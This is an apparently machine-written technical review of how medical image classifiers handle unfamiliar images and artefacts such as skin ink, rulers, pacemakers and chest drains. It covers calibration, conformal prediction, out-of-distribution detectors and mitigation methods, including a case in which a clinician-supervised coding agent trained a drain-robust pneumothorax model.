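How developers build an ensemble also affects how reliable its confidence is. Many reuse the networks from cross-validation, in which each network trains on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared these groups with true deep ensembles at outlining structures in medical images. Both outlined the structures about equally well, but the true ensembles were more reliably calibrated and better at detecting failures. Networks from cross-validation can disagree just because one of them never trained on a rare case.

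### Confidence at another hospital

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two CNNs on CheXpert and tested them on X-rays from a different hospital (MIMIC-CXR). The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.13. For pneumothorax and fluid around the lung, the models' average confidence in their wrong predictions was 0.70 to 0.83.

The study did not report the same figure for errors at the original hospital, so it does not show that the move made wrong predictions more confident. But good average calibration offered little protection against confident errors. ResNet-50's pneumothorax probabilities had the smallest calibration error of the four combinations, about 0.02, yet its wrong predictions were the most confident. Errors were probably too rare to affect the average much.

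Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by a constant chosen on familiar images. The models were slightly underconfident on 202 CheXpert images, so the constants were below 1 and pushed all probabilities away from 0.5. This raised the average confidence of wrong predictions at the new hospital in all four combinations, to between 0.74 and 0.86.

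With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how predictions rank by confidence, because it scales every logit by the same factor. A clinic that refers the least confident 20% of cases would refer the same patients before and after. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that ensembles could improve this ranking on everyday photographs, but temperature scaling did not. It also tested tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, and concluded that models which withhold uncertain answers become overconfident in wrong ones as images change. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) had similarly concluded that none of the common confidence scores reliably prevented confident errors on corrupted images, new forms of disease and images from new scanners.

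### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses. One common version adds diagnoses in order of probability until their total passes a cut-off. Developers choose the cut-off on a labelled calibration sample so that the set *C*(*x*) contains the correct diagnosis at least as often as they require:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

With *α* = 0.1, the prediction set includes the right answer for at least 90% of patients on average. A larger set signals more uncertainty. Unlike a confidence score, the method has a mathematical guarantee, but only if new images come from the same mix as the calibration sample. An artefact missing from that sample breaks this condition.

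Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on tissue images from five clinics. They trained and calibrated on images from three of the clinics. At those three, the prediction sets contained the correct answer at least as often as promised, but at the other two they fell short of the promised rate. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it.

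Average coverage can also hide low coverage for a particular disease. On HAM10000, the prediction sets met the overall target, but they included the correct answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) therefore measures coverage for the disease with the lowest coverage when it moves skin models from HAM10000 to other collections.

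The sets add little when there are only two diagnoses. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a program could meet a 90% target by answering "benign or malignant" for nine patients in ten and giving the wrong diagnosis for the tenth.

Recalibration might not protect patients whose images contain a rare artefact. If ink were as common at a new clinic as in ISIC 2019, a sample of 1,000 images would include only about 25 with ink. The sets could then leave out the correct diagnosis for most inked lesions and still meet the 90% target overall.

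## Which artefacts do automatic detectors miss?

The best automatic detectors recognise X-rays of the wrong body part almost without error, but the same methods can miss a small mark on an ordinary image. In one test on chest X-rays, several standard detectors had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.60 for pacemakers absent from training. Many detectors also found ink on skin images less reliably when it differed in colour from the lesion. Because unseen artefacts are usually rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could raise hundreds of false alarms per 1,000 images.

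### Four families of detector

A detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags those that pass a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in whether the score comes from the classifier's output, its hidden features, a change to its training, or a separate model.

Softmax confidence is the simplest output-based score. It depends only on the gap between logits, so with two diagnoses, an image with logits of 4 and 1 gets the same confidence (0.95) as one with logits of 1 and −2. Another score, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit. It scores these images 4 and 1, so it can flag the second, which matches neither diagnosis well. MaxLogit fails if the artefact itself raises a logit.

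Feature-based detectors include the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of every training image and measures how far a new image's features are from, for example, the fifth-closest match. If this distance were below 3 for 95% of ordinary test images, a clinic could flag any image with a distance above 3. Like output-based scores, this method works on an existing classifier without retraining.

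In *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* (2023), Wollek, Willem and colleagues trained a copy of CheXNet on chest X-rays mixed with a few thousand other pictures, such as X-rays of hands and everyday photographs. They trained the network to label a healthy chest "no finding" and to reject all 15 labels, including "no finding", for the other pictures. The system accepts an image only if at least one label's score passes its threshold, so it should reject a knee X-ray. The training would not necessarily help it reject a chest X-ray with a pacemaker, because that image still looks like a chest X-ray.

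Detectors in the last family use a separate model, such as a diffusion model trained only on artefact-free images. The detector adds noise to a new image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original. A model never trained on ink tends to fill an inked area with plain skin, so the two images differ greatly there. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) contrasts this approach with programs trained on labelled examples of artefacts. One such program, GrandQC, was trained on 420 tissue slides on which people had outlined the artefacts. These programs work well for the kinds of artefact in their labels, but they aren't trained to detect new kinds.

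### Pacemakers and the choice of layer

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested detectors on a real artefact, the pacemaker. They went through half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand because the dataset's own label for support devices was not precise enough. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lung using only X-rays without any device, then measured how well each detector separated new device-free X-rays from those with a pacemaker.

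| Detector | AUROC, ResNet18 | AUROC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| Mahalanobis score, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| Mahalanobis scores, sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis score, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Mahalanobis scores, best group of layers | 0.768 | 0.770 |

Researchers usually calculate the Mahalanobis score at the last hidden layer, but that layer gave the worst results. This may be because its features keep mainly the information needed for the diagnosis, and a model can recognise fluid without information about a pacemaker.

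No single layer was best at detecting every artefact. Early layers were best at detecting grey squares that the researchers added to X-rays, while a white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Weighting the layers to best detect one shape made detection of the other worse. The best layer for detecting pacemakers also differed from the best layer in a second real test, in which networks trained on men's X-rays were given women's. Anthony and colleagues later noted that the best layer for one artefact can be the least effective for another.

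This supports running several detectors at different depths of the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided ResNet18 into four groups of layers, gave each group its own detector, and flagged an image if any of the four detected an artefact. Across pacemakers and women's X-rays together, the balanced accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers.

Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the thresholds and weights on the same kinds of image they were trying to detect. They also identified the best layer and best group in the table using the pacemaker results, and a hospital would not have such results for a new device. Adding detectors also adds false alarms. If four independent detectors each flagged 5% of ordinary images, together they would flag about 19%.

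Even an AUROC of 0.77 may overstate how well the detectors found the pacemaker itself. People with pacemakers tend to be older and to have heart disease, so their X-rays probably differ in other ways. The squares don't have this problem because the researchers added them to the same X-rays they used for comparison.

### Ink and colour charts

Anthony and colleagues then asked whether an artefact's colour affects detection. They tested 40 methods with 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks of skin images, chest X-rays and photographs of factory products. For each classifier design, they trained 25 networks from different random seeds.

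The artefacts in skin images were sorted by how far their average colour was from the reddish brown average of the lesions. Red ink and red, orange and yellow colour charts counted as similar. Green, purple and black ink counted as dissimilar, as did green, blue, black and grey charts. The table gives AUROCs for four of the detectors with ResNet18.

| Detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, dissimilar colour | Charts, similar colour | Charts, dissimilar colour |
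|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Most of the 40 methods did worse on artefacts with dissimilar colours. On average, the AUROC fell by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for output-based ones. This is surprising because a green mark should stand out more than a reddish one on an image of a brown mole. The effect is named after an experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

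The best detector depends on the artefact. The Mahalanobis score found nearly all the charts, while softmax confidence performed close to chance. Softmax confidence did slightly better on green, purple and black ink, and almost all the ink in the collection was purple or black.

The size of the colour effect is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 2,342 in the dissimilar group. The result does not depend on a single network, since 25 were trained, but all 25 were tested on the same 22 images. The chart comparison has many more similar images (947, compared with 1,186 dissimilar ones), and its effect is much smaller. When the published ResNet18 results are averaged separately for ink and charts, feature-based methods drop by about 12 points on ink and 2 points on charts. Output-based methods also drop by about 2 points on charts, so the difference between the two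 families comes from the ink results.

The result also depends on the choice of layer. Anthony and colleagues note that with some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no more easily than purple or black. But the gap between colours seen with ResNet18 also appeared with VGG16, where the score's AUROC was 0.80 for red ink and 0.52 for the other colours.

### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

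Images with red charts may differ from those with blue charts in more than colour, for example because they come from different clinics. To isolate the effect of colour, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts but kept their texture. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938 when they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and rose from 0.954 to 0.961 when they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion.

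These changes are small but in the expected direction. The nearest-neighbour results were less clear, since recolouring in either direction lowered the AUROC. The editing itself may have made some charts harder to detect.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and then added squares covering 1% of the picture. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. When they darkened the heart in every image and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.3%.

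The reversal is the best evidence for the effect because the squares were artificial, so differences between patients or clinics cannot explain it. The cause is still not fully clear, because darkening the hearts changed both the part of the image the diagnosis depends on and which brightness levels were common in the training images. Either change could have affected the detector.

Deep SVDD, a separate model that learns a compact summary of ordinary images and measures each new image's distance from it, also did worse at detecting artefacts with dissimilar colours. It is trained without diagnoses, so its results cannot depend on which parts of an image the classifier uses to identify disease. At least part of the effect may therefore come from the images themselves.

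### Why a large colour difference can count for little

Anthony and colleagues propose that feature-based scores miss some artefacts because of how they treat variation. The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to shifts in directions where the features normally vary a lot, so it will hardly change if ink mostly shifts the features in those directions.

To test this, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images' features vary most. They measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (a rank correlation of 0.47). This makes sense for skin images, since skin tone and lighting vary between ordinary photographs.

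The correlation is moderate, and the explanation covers why a large colour difference might add little to the score, but not why reddish ink should score higher than green. The network's filters may respond more strongly to colours found in lesions, in which case reddish ink would change more of the features weighted heavily in the score.

### Attempts to reduce the colour effect

Anthony and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the networks depend less on colour, with inconsistent results. Slight variation raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71 on dissimilar ink and from 0.77 to 0.86 on red ink, so the gap between them grew slightly. For softmax confidence, it improved detection of dissimilar ink but worsened detection of red ink. Heavy variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 percentage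 points.

Removing the colour-sensitive directions worked better. The researchers used the colour charts to find the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, then removed them from the features before calculating the score. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76 on dissimilar ink and stayed at about 0.77 on red ink. The extra step added only about two milliseconds per image.

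The method made a related score, XOOD-M, worse on both kinds of ink. Deleting ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC below 0.60, probably because it removed useful information. The researchers compared different numbers of directions on test images, so the result for five is somewhat inflated. The method also needs example artefacts in several colours. It transferred from charts to ink, but it may not help with an artefact that differs in shape or texture.

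One of the 40 methods, DDPM-MSE, showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. It is a diffusion detector that compares the original and rebuilt images pixel by pixel, without using the classifier's features. This made it more consistent but not more accurate. The study's two diffusion detectors had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.71 on dissimilar ink, about the same as the nearest-neighbour method. DDPM-MSE also took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis score.

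### Results from other medical benchmarks

Feature-based detectors have a clearer advantage on benchmarks with larger differences between images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 methods on 14 datasets of tissue images, surgical video and brain scans. In the tests they considered riskiest for patients, with changes such as new cell types or unfamiliar surgical instruments, the average AUROC was 0.786 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.532 for softmax confidence. DICE, which did fairly well on rulers after tuning, came last with 0.445.

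Some classifiers were more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. One that identified surgical instruments gave an average probability of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", correctly or not. On video of a different operation with robotic instruments, the average for the same label was 94%. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that detectors that did well on everyday photographs often did poorly on medical images, so a hospital cannot choose one from rankings based on everyday photographs.

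The hardest cases for the detectors included moderate surgical smoke. The smoke was often in parts of the image without an instrument, so a network trained to identify instruments probably captured little information about it. The researchers expect smoke to be easier to detect with a network trained to identify organs, because it could hide or change the visual information that network uses. This fits the pacemaker results, where the detectors also relied on features learned for another purpose.

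Anthony and colleagues left out foundation models, whose training images might have included the test artefacts. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) tested medical models that match images with written labels. On wide-angle photographs of the retina, a confidence score had an AUROC of 0.424, so the model tended to be more confident on these than on standard photographs. Confidence did about as badly on the chest X-ray and tissue tests, with AUROCs of 0.447 and 0.453.

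PROTON stores the features of recent images that the model classified with high confidence and measures how far each new image lies from them. Combining this distance with confidence raised the three AUROCs to 0.663, 0.904 and 0.842. But the method needs ordinary images for comparison. When only 10% of the incoming retinal images were ordinary, the AUROC fell to 0.509. A clinic that replaced all its cameras at once could face this problem.

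The next table compares confidence with the Mahalanobis score calculated from the network's final features.

| Unfamiliar images | Output-based score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of other body parts (Wollek and colleagues) | 0.726 | 0.982 |
| Brain MRI from another scanner or with other settings (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 0.370 | 0.963 |
| Wide-angle retinal photographs (Das and colleagues) | 0.424 | 0.686 |
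| Chest X-rays with a pacemaker (Anthony and Kamnitsas) | 0.584 | 0.571 |

The networks and tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 0.982 for other body parts and 0.571 for pacemakers is large. A developer who tested a detector only on hands and knees would learn almost nothing about whether it could find a device in a chest X-ray.

Wollek and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting images of other body parts to 0.999 by adding both photographs and non-chest X-rays to the training images. Adding photographs alone gave 0.913. Adding up to a few thousand extra images did not noticeably reduce diagnostic accuracy.

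Small differences are hard to detect outside medicine too. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), several feature-based methods reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 when artistic versions of the same objects replaced photographs, but most methods scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on realistic computer-generated pictures.

Output-based scores are sometimes useful. *CURE-OOD* (2026) grouped CT scans by settings such as exposure time and found that changes in these settings shifted the model's logits, which could help a detector.

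### False alarms per 1,000 images

An AUROC does not say how many false alarms a clinic will get, because that depends on the threshold and on how common the artefact is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images (2%) contain an unseen artefact and that the clinic wants to find 16 of them, or 80%. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary images and one for images with the artefact, then

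$$\text{false alarm rate} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.8) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With an AUROC of 0.75, the false-positive rate is 45.5%, so the detector would flag 446 of the 980 ordinary images along with the 16 artefacts.

| AUROC | A test with a similar result | False alarms per 1,000 images | Share of flagged images with the artefact |
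|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | Dissimilar ink, Mahalanobis score | 618 | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | Pacemakers, best single layer | 446 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | Dissimilar colour charts, Mahalanobis score | 67 | 19% |
| 0.98 | X-rays of other body parts, Mahalanobis score | 19 | 46% |

Real scores rarely follow exact bell curves, so the true counts could be much higher or lower. Even so, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would be hard to use. By this calculation, a doctor would have to check 462 images to find 16 artefacts, some of which would not have changed the diagnosis.

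A stricter threshold would reduce the work but miss more artefacts. If the clinic accepted false alarms on only 5% of ordinary images, it would have 49 false alarms to check, and the detector would find about 5 of the 20 artefacts.

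## What reduces the effect of artefacts?

Developers can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a known artefact. One method raised a melanoma classifier's AUROC on images with rulers from 0.83 to 0.96. Another raised a pneumothorax classifier's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on X-rays where the presence or absence of a chest drain was misleading. Both methods need labels showing which images contain the artefact, so they don't protect against unanticipated artefacts. Keeping artefacts out of the image requires no labels, but it is impossible for a drain or a pacemaker.

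| Measure | What people must know in advance | Use against an unseen artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing before marking, guided capture | Nothing about the model | Yes, if the artefact is avoidable |
| Cropping and digital removal | Where the artefact is in each image | Yes, once someone has noticed it |
| Scanner harmonisation | Which scanner took each image, and often the diagnosis | Only with images from the new scanner |
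| Varied training data | Nothing | Partly |
| Augmentation | Roughly what the artefact looks like | Partly |
| Balanced training, unlearning | Which training images contain the artefact | No |
| Correction through model internals | A few examples, or a way to recognise the artefact | No |
| Recalibration | Whether each image, including each new one, contains the artefact | No |

### Photographing before marking

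The simplest way to avoid ink is to photograph the lesion before drawing on the skin. *DermAI* (Bezerra, dos Santos and colleagues) describes a smartphone app that makes this part of consultations at a university hospital in Brazil. Its guidelines for clinicians are to leave the skin unmarked until the picture is taken, centre the lesion with on-screen guides and hold the phone about 5 cm away. The app crops the picture to a central square. A small neural network then checks for blur, poor exposure and compression faults, and the app prompts the user to retake a bad picture. The network does not check for ink or rulers, so avoiding them depends on clinicians following the guidelines.

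The researchers trained several CNNs on the app's images, on a public collection of smartphone images called PAD-UFES-20, or on both. They also used the quality check to filter the public images. The table shows average accuracy at choosing among six diagnoses. DDI, another public collection, has more varied skin tones.

| Training images | Accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 | Accuracy on DDI | Accuracy on the app's images |
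|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 16.7% | 49.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20, filtered | 78.2% | 15.8% | 52.0% |
| The app's images | 71.8% | 41.5% | 80.4% |
| Filtered PAD-UFES-20 and the app's images | 85.1% | 57.0% | 85.1% |

Filtering alone raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on two collections. It did not help on DDI, where accuracy stayed close to the 17% expected from guessing. Adding the app's images helped much more, but this also added more patients, skin tones and phones to the training data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from having fewer artefacts.

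*Skin Deep Unlearning*, by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, argues that changing how every dermatologist uses markings and rulers is unrealistic. Such a change could also make doctors' own work worse, because the markings and rulers serve a purpose. Better photography would not remove artefacts from the many images that hospitals have already stored.

### Removing the artefact from the picture

Cropping out the ink by hand removed most of Moleanalyzer-Pro's false alarms in the 2019 experiment. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important information, which makes it slow and expensive. Cropping also cannot help when the ink crosses the lesion.

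Software can erase an artefact without cropping the image, but the pixels to replace must first be identified, which takes a lot of work. For the artefact outlines that Wegley and colleagues published for ISIC 2019, annotators traced the ink by hand, and three reviewers then had to check the results.

On HAM10000, the neural network that drew the first hair and ruler outlines labelled 98.2% of pixels correctly, but most pixels contain no hair, so high pixel accuracy is easy to achieve. Its Jaccard index, which is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area that either covers, was only 0.65. Erasing everything inside such outlines would leave some hair behind or replace some healthy skin.

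Inpainting fills the erased area using the surrounding pixels. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* tested it on the network trained without dark corners. On images with large dark corners, the network's specificity was 0.01, so it mistook almost every benign lesion for melanoma. Inpainting greatly improved specificity, to 0.50, but the network still mistook half of the benign lesions for melanoma. The inpainting may have left traces that affected the network, or these lesions may have been harder to classify for other reasons.

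Image generators can produce more convincing repairs. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to remove or add marks such as pacemakers, with a mask that limits the changes to one area. The mask matters because a generator can also change the signs of disease. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) explains how this happens in programs that convert one type of image into another. Such a program learns to make its output resemble a target collection as a whole, so it may add signs of disease to a healthy patient's image if the collection contains too many sick patients, or remove real signs if it contains too few. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors never diagnose from images converted this way.

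### Harmonising scanners

Harmonisation adjusts images so that those from different machines look alike. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, designed a cautious version that applies one brightness curve to the whole X-ray. A small network chooses a series of numbers *α*, each between −1 and 1, and uses them to change the brightness *I* of every pixel in steps, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

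$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \alpha_n I_{n-1}(1-I_{n-1})$$

With *α* = 0.4, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while pure black and pure white stay the same. The curve gives pixels of equal brightness the same new brightness, so it cannot add a false shadow or erase an individual spot. Most other methods adjust each pixel separately, and Lu and colleagues warn that this can add hidden artefacts or remove subtle signs of disease.

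In a test on a network that grades breast density, the curve raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.89 for mammograms from one unfamiliar machine, although applying the usual display range alone had raised it to 0.80. For mammograms from a second machine, the AUROC stayed at 0.90.

For pneumonia, the share of flagged X-rays that really showed the disease rose from 55% to 71%, but sensitivity fell from 97% to 73%. Among 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, that means about 48 fewer false alarms and 24 more missed cases. A higher decision threshold might have had a similar effect without changing the images, and the published figures can't rule this out.

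The method also needs several hundred labelled images from the new machine. The training images for the second mammography machine did not include the least dense or the densest breasts. The curve then made the darkest images too bright and the brightest too dark.

For brain MRI, researchers more often correct the measurements taken from a scan than the picture itself. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, describe ComBat, the adjustment that failed to hide the scanner in the liver study. In simplified form, it changes a measurement *y* to

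$$y' = \frac{y - e - \gamma}{\delta} + e$$

Here *e* is the expected value for a person of that age, sex and diagnosis, *γ* is the amount the scanner adds on average, and *δ* is the factor by which it multiplies differences between people. Suppose the expected thickness of part of the brain's outer layer is 2.5 mm, and the scanner adds 0.2 mm and doubles the differences. A measurement of 3.1 mm then becomes (3.1 − 2.5 − 0.2)/2 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm.

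Reinhardt and colleagues applied ComBat and a new version of it to 2,108 scans from 58 sites. Beforehand, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points they measured in the brain. Afterwards, it did so at fewer than 0.5%.

The expected value has to take disease into account. Otherwise, if one site scanned mostly people with Alzheimer's disease, ComBat might correct their thinner brain tissue as if the scanner had caused it. But a clinic does not yet know a new patient's diagnosis. Using the diagnosis also makes the method hard to evaluate. Reinhardt and colleagues harmonised the scans using each person's diagnosis and then tested how well the results predicted that same diagnosis, so the adjustment could have added information about the diagnosis to the data. The gains were smaller and less consistent for memory and thinking scores, which the adjustment had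 not used.

Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, proved that removing every trace of the scanner has a cost. They measured mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, and a model's features contain no trace of the scanner *s*, its prediction *ŷ* satisfies

$$I(y,\hat{y}) \leq \min_s I(y,x|s)$$

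The argument is that fully harmonised features must carry the same amount of information about the diagnosis for every scanner. Even for images from the best scanner, they cannot carry more than the worst scanner's images contain. Adding one very noisy scanner to the training data could therefore make a fully harmonised model worse on sharp images.

Moyer and Golland also considered a disease that appears at only one hospital. Accurate predictions of that disease would reveal which images came from that hospital, so a model that keeps no information about the hospital must make errors on it. They still consider harmonisation useful, but expect that removing only some of the information about the scanner will usually work better than removing all of it.

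### Changing the training images

Varied training images let a model learn that a mark can appear with any diagnosis. Augmentation creates this variety by altering copies of the training images, as in the experiment where adding dark corners reduced false alarms. Moyer and Golland note that their limit does not apply to augmentation. However, the developer has to guess what kind of change will occur, and broad changes can make a model worse. Random colour changes gave inconsistent results for artefact detectors, and strong ones made the classifier less accurate.

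If an artefact is linked to the diagnosis, developers can balance the training data to remove the link. For example, if 75% of the training X-rays with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without, developers can count each X-ray with a drain but no pneumothorax three times, and do the same for each X-ray with a pneumothorax but no drain. Both rates are then 50%, so the drain no longer helps to predict the diagnosis.

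Balancing requires a drain label for every training image. It also fails if one of the four combinations has no images, because there are no examples to weight. Edited images might fill the gap. Cooke and colleagues developed RoentMod partly because existing tests could identify shortcuts but not correct them during training. Like any edited X-ray, images made for this purpose could also contain unrequested changes.

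### Unlearning ink and rulers

Unlearning trains a network so that its features no longer reveal whether an artefact is present. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei gave a melanoma classifier a second output, trained to detect the artefact from the same features as the diagnosis. The training algorithm adjusts the shared layers to reduce

$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda L_{\text{artefact}}$$

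where each *L* is the error of one output and *λ* sets the strength of the unlearning. Because of the minus sign, the algorithm favours features that make the diagnosis easy to predict and the artefact hard to detect. This technique is called gradient reversal. Another technique, confusion loss, pushes the second output towards giving "artefact" and "no artefact" equal probabilities.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei deliberately strengthened the association between artefacts and melanoma in their training data. Starting with 35,574 ISIC images, they removed those of benign lesions marked with ink and added 20 altered copies of each image of a melanoma marked with ink. They made a similar training set for rulers. They then tested the networks on the Heidelberg pairs of photographs, adding rulers digitally because the original ruler images were not available. The table gives average AUROCs over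 six training runs.

| Training method | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method for each artefact recovered about 60% of the AUROC lost to ink and 75% of that lost to rulers, without clearly worsening performance on clean images. Both artefacts still lowered the AUROC. A different method was best for each, and a developer could not have known in advance which to choose. The results also don't cover false alarms at a fixed threshold, and ink harmed Moleanalyzer-Pro's performance mostly by increasing these.

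Bissoto, Valle and Avila had earlier tried to train a model to unlearn seven artefacts at once and concluded that the technique was not ready. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that the seven extra outputs may have interfered with each other.

They also tried to make the models unlearn differences between cameras, using image size as a rough guide to which camera took each picture. Most of the test images came from other collections, so this is closer to a test on unfamiliar equipment. One unlearning method, confusion loss, raised the AUROC in 18 of 25 combinations of network design and test set, in one case from 0.768 to 0.857. It lowered the AUROC on all five test sets with one design, ResNet-101.

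### A coding agent and the chest drain

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes an experiment that combined balancing with unlearning. The researchers gave clinicians a coding agent, a program based on Claude Opus 4.6 that writes and runs code from ordinary written requests. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on chest drains.

The agent proposed training a drain detector first, because ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels for most images. After the clinician agreed, it used the detector's output to balance the training images and to apply gradient reversal. It also blended pairs of images and softened the labels, which are general techniques against overconfidence and overfitting. The agent could make up to 30 rounds of changes and never had access to the test images.

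| Measure on ChestX-ray14 | Without the drain request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with drains (0 means no link) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that came from X-rays with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed pneumothoraces that had no drain | 84% | 32% |

In the end, 19% of the false alarms came from X-rays with a drain, close to the roughly 16% expected if drains had no influence. The model also improved on patients without a drain in all five test collections. Their AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR and from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, both public collections, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan.

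At its default threshold, the final model detected 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain but only 55% of those with one. The correction may have gone slightly too far, or the treated pneumothoraces may have been smaller and harder to see. The lower detection rate in patients with drains is a reasonable tradeoff for software meant to find undiagnosed patients, but it makes the model a poor choice for checking whether a treated lung has recovered. The agent's instructions for users include a warning against using the model on patients who already have a drain.

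The same unchecked software labelled drains for both training and testing, so the results would not reveal any remaining reliance on drains that the software missed. The agent also made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much balancing or unlearning contributed.

### Correcting a model from the inside

Labelling every training image takes a lot of work. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that can start from a few examples. It has four steps: find a suspicious pattern, build a representation of it, correct the model and test the model again.

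The representation is a direction in the network's features, the one along which images with the artefact differ from images without it. If *h* is that direction and *a*(*x*) is the list of features for an image, the score

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

is high when the artefact is likely to be present. Software ranks all the images by this score, and a person checks those at the top and corrects any wrong labels. Recalculating the direction with the new labels makes the next ranking more accurate. The same direction can show where in the picture the artefact is, and Pahde and colleagues used it to outline rulers, adhesive patches and pacemakers.

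They report that the framework found and reduced biases in CNNs and transformers on four medical tasks. They also warn that a network may not store an artefact separately from real evidence. In a melanoma model, for example, the features for suspicious colours in a lesion may overlap with those for natural skin tone, so removing one could damage the other.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, leave the artefact in the features and train the model not to use it. In the simplest case, only the final layer is trained, with weights *w*, and *v* is the direction for drains. Training then reduces

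$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda (w \cdot v)^2$$

If *w·v* is 3, a drain that shifts the features by 0.4 along this direction adds 1.2 to the logit, about as much as the ink in the earlier worked example. The penalty pushes *w·v* towards zero, and at zero the same shift adds nothing.

One study used 1,152 CheXpert X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a chest drain and no healthy patient did. To find this shortcut automatically, the researchers split the neural network's features into simpler patterns and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how unrelated each pattern was to the disease. Besides drains, this method identified heart-monitor leads, text and image borders.

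The main measure was the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of drain and disease. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions of the new method matched or exceeded that figure. But each combination had only 25 test patients, so 56% is about 14 correct answers, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

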